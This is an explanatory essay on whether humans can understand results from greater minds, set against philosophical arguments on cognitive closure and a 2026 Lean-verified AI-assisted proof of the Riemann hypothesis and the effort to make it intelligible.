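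Understanding seems to require knowing what the steps are for. Stan Letovsky studied this question for a doctoral thesis in AI in the 1980s. He recorded what programmers said aloud while they worked on software, and built a computer model of how someone might recognize familiar patterns in it (Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*). A programmer who sees a loop that adds each number in a list to a running total thinks of it as finding a sum, and no longer needs to follow each addition. Although universality guarantees that a person could follow the additions, some computations may have no summary short enough for a person to hold in mind.

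### Writing, tools and smaller parts

Deutsch responds to worries about capacity by arguing that people have been expanding their memory and speed for thousands of years. Writing stores what the brain cannot, language lets several people work on one problem, and computers do both faster. He told Harris that if an alien's knowledge took up more room than a brain has, we could add storage. In any case, he thinks a lifetime is long enough to learn a great deal and that nobody comes close to filling the brain.

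But working memory is probably a tighter limit than storage. People can store a vast number of facts but can keep only a few things in mind at once. Few can multiply 347 by 86 in their heads, yet a child can do it on paper, because the problem splits into small steps that involve only two or three digits each and hardly depend on one another.

Some problems are harder to split into parts. In 2005 Graeme Halford and colleagues asked people to interpret graphs in which the effect of one variable depended on others. For example, people might prefer fresh cake to frozen if it was chocolate but not if it was carrot, and this might also depend on the icing. Accuracy fell when the number of variables rose from three to four, and with five, participants did no better than chance. A computer could check a relation among fifty variables, and a person could write it down, but perhaps nobody could understand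 it as a whole.

The best reply is that the parts working memory holds can vary in size. A child reads letter by letter, while an adult takes in whole words. Physicists treat energy as a single idea, though it took generations to work out. Each new idea of this kind frees working memory for others, so nobody can say that working memory puts a particular theory permanently out of reach. Chess gives this some support. David Manheim notes in *Davidmanheim's Shortform* (2025) that people watching AlphaZero's games can mostly see what it is doing, though he leaves open whether minds in other fields could become impossible to understand.

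Building up ideas this way takes time. A mathematician may study for twenty years before reaching the edge of a field. If an idea required two hundred years of preparation, people could learn any one of the steps toward it, but nobody would live long enough to learn them all. A group can divide the work, as engineers do with an airliner that has millions of parts, but then only the group as a whole has the explanation. Computer-checked proofs can already appear faster than people can understand them. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that almost none of the 372 results OpenAI released in October 2026 had yet been understood by anyone.

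### Cognitive closure

The linguist Noam Chomsky has long distinguished problems that human minds are equipped to solve from mysteries that are beyond them. Rats can learn to run many mazes, but not one that requires a turn at every prime-numbered fork, because they cannot form the concept of a prime number. He thinks that people must have limits too. An inborn structure that lets children learn language quickly from little evidence also makes some possible languages very hard to learn, and he expects the abilities behind science to be limited in a similar way.

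The philosopher Colin McGinn applied this idea to consciousness in 1989. He thinks that some property of the brain provides an entirely natural explanation of consciousness, but that we can never form the concept of that property. When we look inward we find experiences but no brain, and when we examine a brain we find only matter arranged in space. He adds that anything we infer from observing matter will be more of the same kind. This last premise is doubtful, because physicists inferred quantum states from observations of ordinary instruments, and quantum states are unlike anything they observed.

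Thomas Nagel, another philosopher, made a more general argument in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). People whose mental age never rises above nine cannot understand relativity or Gödel's theorem. Nagel imagined a species whose members all had this limit. They would have a language and know many things, but the truths of physics would hold whether or not anyone could grasp them. Nagel reasoned that if such a species is possible, there could also be beings who understand things we cannot, just as we understand things this species cannot.

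Nagel's people, who have the minds of nine-year-olds, are a difficult case for the argument from universality. A nine-year-old can follow 22 written rules, which are enough to run any program if there is enough paper, and yet these people would not understand relativity. Deutsch would probably say that they lack speed or memory, which technology could supply. That may be true, but then we could also lack the speed or memory to grasp what a greater mind understands.

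In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued against cognitive closure, the idea that some problems are beyond human understanding. He pointed out that a monkey cannot even understand questions about electrons, so it is not baffled by them, whereas people can ask about consciousness and free will. He also argued that grammar lets a speaker understand an unlimited number of sentences. If a problem has a solution, some book of ordinary sentences presumably states it, and someone who can understand each sentence should be able to understand the book.

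Dennett's first point weakens the comparison with animals, but it cannot rule out questions we are unable to ask. The argument from grammar fails for Nagel's people, who also speak a language with unlimited sentences but could not follow a physics textbook. Someone who can read every sentence still won't understand the last chapter if that requires keeping too many earlier ideas in mind.

In 2017, Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry distinguished between being unable to arrive at a true theory of something and having the theory but being unable to grasp it intuitively. They argue that McGinn shows at most that some theories are hard to grasp intuitively, which does not put the theories themselves out of reach. Nobody can picture how a particle behaves in quantum mechanics, but physicists can state the theory, calculate with it and test it.

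This is a good answer to McGinn, but it gives up part of Deutsch's claim. A greater mind might see at a glance why a theory holds, while people could only write it down and confirm its predictions. People would then have the theory without all of that mind's understanding of it. No philosopher has produced a convincing example of a truth that people can never grasp, but this is weak evidence that there are none, since people would have trouble recognizing one.

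### LeCun and Hassabis

The dispute reached a wider public in December 2025, when two leading AI researchers argued over whether human intelligence is general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, told a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. He said people are highly specialized and only seem general to themselves. He gave the example of chess, where people lack the memory and speed to explore many lines of play.

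Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called this "just plain incorrect" and accused LeCun of confusing general with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialize to some extent, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies in practice. But he described brains and the largest AI models as approximate Turing machines, which could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He was more struck that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, along with science and the Boeing 747, than that people are weak at the game.

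LeCun replied with a calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibers. If each is on or off, a visual task is a rule that answers yes or no to every possible pattern. With three fibers there are 2<sup>3</sup>, or eight, patterns and 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, such rules. With a million fibers, the number of rules is 2 raised to the power 2<sup>1,000,000</sup>. Describing all the connections in a brain takes perhaps 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, so brains could carry out at most 2 raised to the power 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> of these rules, a vanishingly small share.

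The calculation is right, but it does not set people apart from greater minds. The exponent 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> has more than 300,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80, so no machine anyone could build would handle more than a tiny fraction of the rules either. Nearly all of the rules are also lists of arbitrary answers, which nobody would need to understand to understand the world.

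LeCun granted that a trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper could carry out any computation, but said people would be horribly inefficient at most computations. He and Hassabis therefore agree on much of the substance and differ over what should be called "general." Hassabis's point matters more for what people could eventually learn, while LeCun's matters more for what they can do in competition with a machine. A chess player could in principle match Stockfish by working through its program by hand. If the program examines ten million positions a second and the player takes a minute over each, the player would need 19 years to reproduce one second of the program's computation.

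## The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, an AI model made by his employer Anthropic, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in their field. Computer checks confirmed the proof within a day, but nobody yet understands all of it. The proof is a real example to study in asking whether people could follow a greater mind, a question people had mostly used thought experiments to consider.

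### What the hypothesis states

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, are divisible only by 1 and themselves. They become rarer as numbers grow, and near a large number *x* about one number in ln *x* is prime. Adding up these chances gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to *x*. For example, there are 78,498 primes up to one million, and the estimate is off by 130, according to plusbeauxjours' fact-checking page *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*

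If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error for any *x* above 2,657 is less than

√*x* ln *x* ÷ 8π

which is about 550 when *x* is a million. So although nobody can predict the next prime from the ones before it, the number of primes never strays far from the estimate.

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + … when *s* is greater than 1. Mathematicians can extend the function to nearly all complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all these other zeros have a real part of exactly ½ and so lie on a single line, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

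Each of these zeros adds a wave to the error in the prime count, and the zero's real part determines how fast the wave grows. With a real part of ½, the wave grows about as fast as √*x*, which is a million when *x* is a trillion. A single zero with a real part of ¾ would add a wave that grows about as fast as *x*<sup>3/4</sup>, which is a billion for the same *x*.

In 2020 Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian reported that the first 12 trillion zeros all lie on the line, but no amount of checking could prove that every zero does. The estimate of the number of primes, for example, is not too low for any number up to 10<sup>19</sup>, yet mathematicians have proved that it becomes too low somewhere before about 1.4 × 10<sup>316</sup>.

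Alpöge and Claude also proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions, which describe, for example, how many primes end in 3. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of theorems by assuming the original hypothesis.

### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes press reports that the number theorist Alpöge guided Claude through months of work. He chose the general approach. Near the end, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me."

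Alpöge started from a version of the hypothesis that mathematicians had proved long before, for number systems in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a simple way to prove results of this kind. Fukui (2026) recounts in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* how Alpöge set out to transfer Stepanov's method to ordinary numbers.

Stepanov showed that an equation has few solutions by building a polynomial that is zero at every one of them. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, even counting a zero several times if the polynomial's derivatives are also zero there. If every solution counts *m* times, there can be at most *D*/*m* solutions. For example, if the degree is 1,000 and each solution counts ten times, there are at most 100 solutions.

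This had no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, because they have no derivatives. The new proof instead uses a chain of about √*x* theta lifts, operations that turn a function with one set of symmetries into a function with another. Each lift serves roughly the same purpose as counting a zero one more time. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting how long the chain should be.

Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, divides the argument into three steps:

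1. The theta lifts and other tools from number theory show that certain sums over primes stay below a limit throughout some very long stretches of numbers, such as the stretch from *Y* to *Y*<sup>3/2</sup>, for values of *Y* as large as one likes.
2. A zero with a real part above ½ would push these sums over the limit somewhere in such a stretch, so no such zero exists.
3. The zeros come in mirror pairs on either side of the line, so there are none on the other side either.

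Nearly all of the difficulty is in the first step. Mathematicians understand the other two well.

### How computers confirmed it within a day

Alpöge released a four-page note and 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of Lean, but he published no paper. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates Lean to 2013 and calls it the most widely adopted tool of its kind.

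A small program called the kernel checks the proof. It accepts a statement only if the statement follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. If it has already accepted "any number divisible by 4 is even" and "12 is divisible by 4," it will accept "12 is even," because the second statement matches the condition in the first. The kernel compares symbols, so it works equally well on statements that nobody understands. If every step passes, the final theorem follows from the axioms.

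A proof can pass and still mislead people. The formal theorem might differ from the one people have in mind, the files might contain an extra assumption, or the kernel might have a bug. Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any proof that an AI writes in Lean. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four on 21 November:

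- The formal statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts had vetted it.
- Dozens of people had compiled the files without errors.
- Two separate tools had confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. Two of them come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false one.

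Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the final theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results behind them.

Human referees have never done anything comparable with a proof of this size. Fukui writes that in 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack balls. After years of work the referees were "99% certain," and a computer check was not complete until 2014.

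A rival proof shows how well the new method works on human mathematics. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the generalized hypothesis, written without AI. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that they found 293 statements that were false as printed and one step that amounted to assuming the hypothesis itself. Masullo's proof therefore failed, although people could read it and nobody could read the correct proof.

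### How much of it people understand

"At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," Buzzard told The Register on 24 November, as McBurnett reports. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish the proof's 17 million lines. They would have seen every step, but would probably have no idea why the proof uses those steps and not others.

The proof's size partly reflects how Alpöge produced it. He let it grow because he couldn't make it readable anyway, and he expected most of it to turn out to be unnecessary. He first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that he was joking and the real figure was about 60,000 (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

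Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a version of about 300,000 lines, which would take ten days to read at the same pace. In *Pruned or Rewritten?*, Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) compared a tidied copy of the original with the short version that the Lean community adopted, to find out how the proof had shrunk so much. Deleting everything that the main theorems do not use would have shortened the tidied copy by only 2.8 percent. Only 47 of the short version's 26,018 definitions and results matched anything in the longer one.

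So the original proof used nearly everything in it, but it took a very long route. The length of a first proof is therefore a poor measure of how hard its ideas are. The short version is still not an explanation. According to its description, "no mathematician has read it through."

### Whether the proof shows a difference in kind

*An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, by the neuroscientist Tony Zador, compares this proof with four others written in Lean. Those four are OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and three that people had found, including Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Zador sorted the steps of each proof into 35 fields of mathematics and counted how often a step in one field used a step in another. The Riemann proof's steps covered the equivalent of 12 evenly used fields, the most of the five, and 29 percent of the links between its steps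 crossed from one field to another, also the highest share.

Zador suggests that Claude proved the hypothesis much as Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, by searching further than a person can. Every theorem follows from the axioms, so finding a proof means finding a path through a huge tree of possible arguments. An AI trained on the literature of every field can search more widely than any specialist. He adds that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics.

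The comparison is suggestive but limited. It covers only two AI proofs, and Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, sorted the steps automatically by the names of files and results. A library of 17 million lines must also include much known mathematics that Mathlib lacks, which would spread it over many fields even if the central idea were narrow. There is also no human proof of the same theorem to compare it with.

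The analogy with Deep Blue also leaves out how the search chooses which steps to try. If an argument has 40 steps and there are 30 possibilities at each, there are about 10<sup>59</sup> paths. A computer that had tried a billion paths a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10<sup>27</sup>. Claude must have had a good sense of which steps were promising, and Alpöge supplied some of it. Yates's comparison to Move 37 is therefore closer. Experts thought that move, from AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, looked like a mistake, but it turned out to be excellent. AlphaGo also searched, but it used a trained network to choose which moves to explore.

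The proof surprised even people who follow AI closely. In March 2026 Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, suggested that proving the hypothesis would probably take either new mathematics or a link between previously unconnected areas. In October he said on a podcast that AI still could not tackle the Riemann hypothesis, that something beyond current AI was needed, and that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Zador, who reports both forecasts, notes that the proof came five weeks after the podcast.

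The October forecast was wrong by more than twenty years. The public could not use Alpöge's model, which Tao (2026) describes as internal in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, but a model that existed within weeks of the forecast is hardly what the forecaster meant by something beyond current AI. The March forecast may turn out to be half right, because linking Stepanov's method to long chains of theta lifts could count as a new connection between areas, even if each area is old.

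*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares AI and human proofs of easier material. Three AI models proved all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements* again without seeing his proofs. The similarity of two proofs was the number of earlier results that both cited, divided by the number that at least one cited. If one proof cites A, B, C and D and another cites B, C, D and E, their similarity is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6. Proofs from separate runs of one model had an average similarity of about 0.68 to each other and 0.37 to Euclid's. About 40 percent of the AI citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13 percent of Euclid's.

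About 68 percent of that model's proofs followed the same path as Euclid's and only cited more or fewer of the steps, so the difference may not reflect a distinct way of thinking. The study also compared the model with only one human author. Two geometry teachers might differ from Euclid, and from each other, just as much.

Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, found that proofs in Mathlib avoid repetition better than OpenAI's proofs do. When an argument needs the same piece several times, its author can shorten the proof by proving that piece once and reusing it. Aryal calculated how much each proof could be shortened this way and how much of that reduction had already been made. Proofs in Mathlib had achieved 73 percent of the possible reduction, and OpenAI's proofs 31 percent. Some apparent differences disappeared under closer study. OpenAI's proofs were longer mostly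 because they relied more on Lean's automatic tools. Volunteers have also polished Mathlib for years, so part of the gap is probably due to comparing first drafts with edited work.

These studies all measure amounts, so none could detect an ability that people lack altogether. A single step that experts could not follow, even after someone had isolated it and explained the terms, would be better evidence of a difference in kind, but nobody has reported one in the Riemann proof.

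There may still be what Adler called a superficial difference in kind. If a theorem requires someone to think about a dozen fields at once, and no human career is long enough to master more than a few, a machine above that threshold can find proofs that no single person could. A group of specialists might find them, but only if each could tell which ideas from their own field the others needed.

### AI results that people absorbed quickly

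Several other AI results of 2026 were much easier to understand. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that month. In a finite-dimensional space with complex coordinates, every linear transformation maps some line through the origin into itself. The problem was whether every bounded linear transformation of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. Claude constructed a transformation that does not. A counterexample can be short because it only requires describing one object and showing that it works.

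In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence used an Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture is roughly that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Scott Aaronson, one of its two namesakes, wrote that month that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

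On 26 October, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis was that every method for solving 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for *n* variables that satisfy a list of short conditions, needs time that grows exponentially with *n*. OpenAI's AI found a faster method, and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days.

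Tao's post ranked three results announced on the same day by how far people had "digested" them. A proof that an ideal fluid can develop infinite speeds in a finite time ranked first. It was written with heavy help from AI, and Alpöge and the other authors had made it readable. A similar proof for fluids with friction, which had a clear strategy but needed a better written version, came second, and the Riemann proof came last.

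AI proofs, like human ones, can therefore be easy or hard to understand. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, spans hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors. Fukui notes that no referee ever read all of it.

Some of what looks like the obscurity of an alien mind may just be careless writing. In *This is normal bad work*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Huiberts (2026) complains that OpenAI split its 372 results of October into 719 files without properly crediting earlier ideas. She writes that a mathematician who submitted such papers would have to revise them.

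### Whether a proof has to give people understanding

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think that the Riemann hypothesis does not yet have a proof in the full sense. After OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, they distinguished two notions of proof. A logical proof is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check. An intelligible proof gives people ideas that they can grasp, share and use in further work. In *After Math* (2026), De Toffoli and Duede argue that a genuine proof has to be both. The two used to go together because nobody could write an enormous logical proof without grasping its main ideas. AI can now produce a logical proof that is not intelligible, which gives people an answer without the ideas behind it.

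De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* applies this to Alpöge's result. It adds that a proof is special because a reader can check it personally instead of taking anyone's word for it.

They are right that something important is missing, but "empty" goes too far. The hundreds of theorems that assumed the hypothesis are now established, and mathematicians can build on them whether or not anyone understands why the hypothesis is true. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can rerun the checks. Relying on those checks means trusting a program, but mathematicians who use the classification of finite simple groups trust a hundred colleagues, who are more likely to have made a mistake.

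In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) divides solving a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and making the result part of the standard theory that students learn. By this division, the Riemann proof has completed two of the five stages. When proofs were scarce, mathematicians could reward the first stage and expect the others to follow. Now that machines produce proofs faster than people can absorb them, Tao wants mathematicians to give more credit for "proof digestion."

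Like the philosophers, Tao regards a verified proof that nobody can properly explain as "incomplete," and he would not publish a result unless its authors could give a clear expert talk on it. The practical difference is that his scheme gives credit for a verified proof as a step toward understanding.

He also warns that better writing will not be enough. A human author's awkward passages often show where the hard part is, while a smooth AI text can make every step look equally easy. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes that universities reward a new kind of work, the "motivated explanation," the way they have rewarded proofs of open problems.

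### The search for a readable argument

Mathematicians immediately began looking for a readable version of the Riemann proof. By 22 November, Rubinstein had directed three AI systems in writing a 265-page guide to the argument for the original hypothesis. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality about primes, and reduces that inequality to thirteen statements that it does not prove. He followed it with a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University, working with Claude, produced a 73-page account that lists the steps it assumes without proof.

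The most recent attempt, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), dates from 2 December and gives a short derivation that draws on Sernau's version and Rubinstein's guide. It explains why a zero off the critical line would leave a trace in a certain average over primes, even if one samples that average only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. But it does not derive the key arithmetic bound that would rule out such a trace, and Rubinstein's guide leaves a gap in much the same place. After twelve days, people could explain why the bound implies the Riemann hypothesis, but not why the bound holds.

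Some people are already using the method without fully understanding it. McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended it to the corresponding hypothesis for families of other number systems, assuming three published theorems hold. Many mathematicians are also eager for an explanation. When the number theorist Jack Thorne spoke about the proof in Cambridge on 1 December, hundreds of them crowded into the lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

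Aaronson expects that distilling the proof's ideas will take years, which would not be unusual for a major theorem. The early progress is encouraging because the proof shrank by a factor of more than fifty in five days, and people already know which part they don't understand. AI is also doing much of the explaining. If it succeeds, mathematicians will have learned from a machine why the theorem is true, as grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's ideas.
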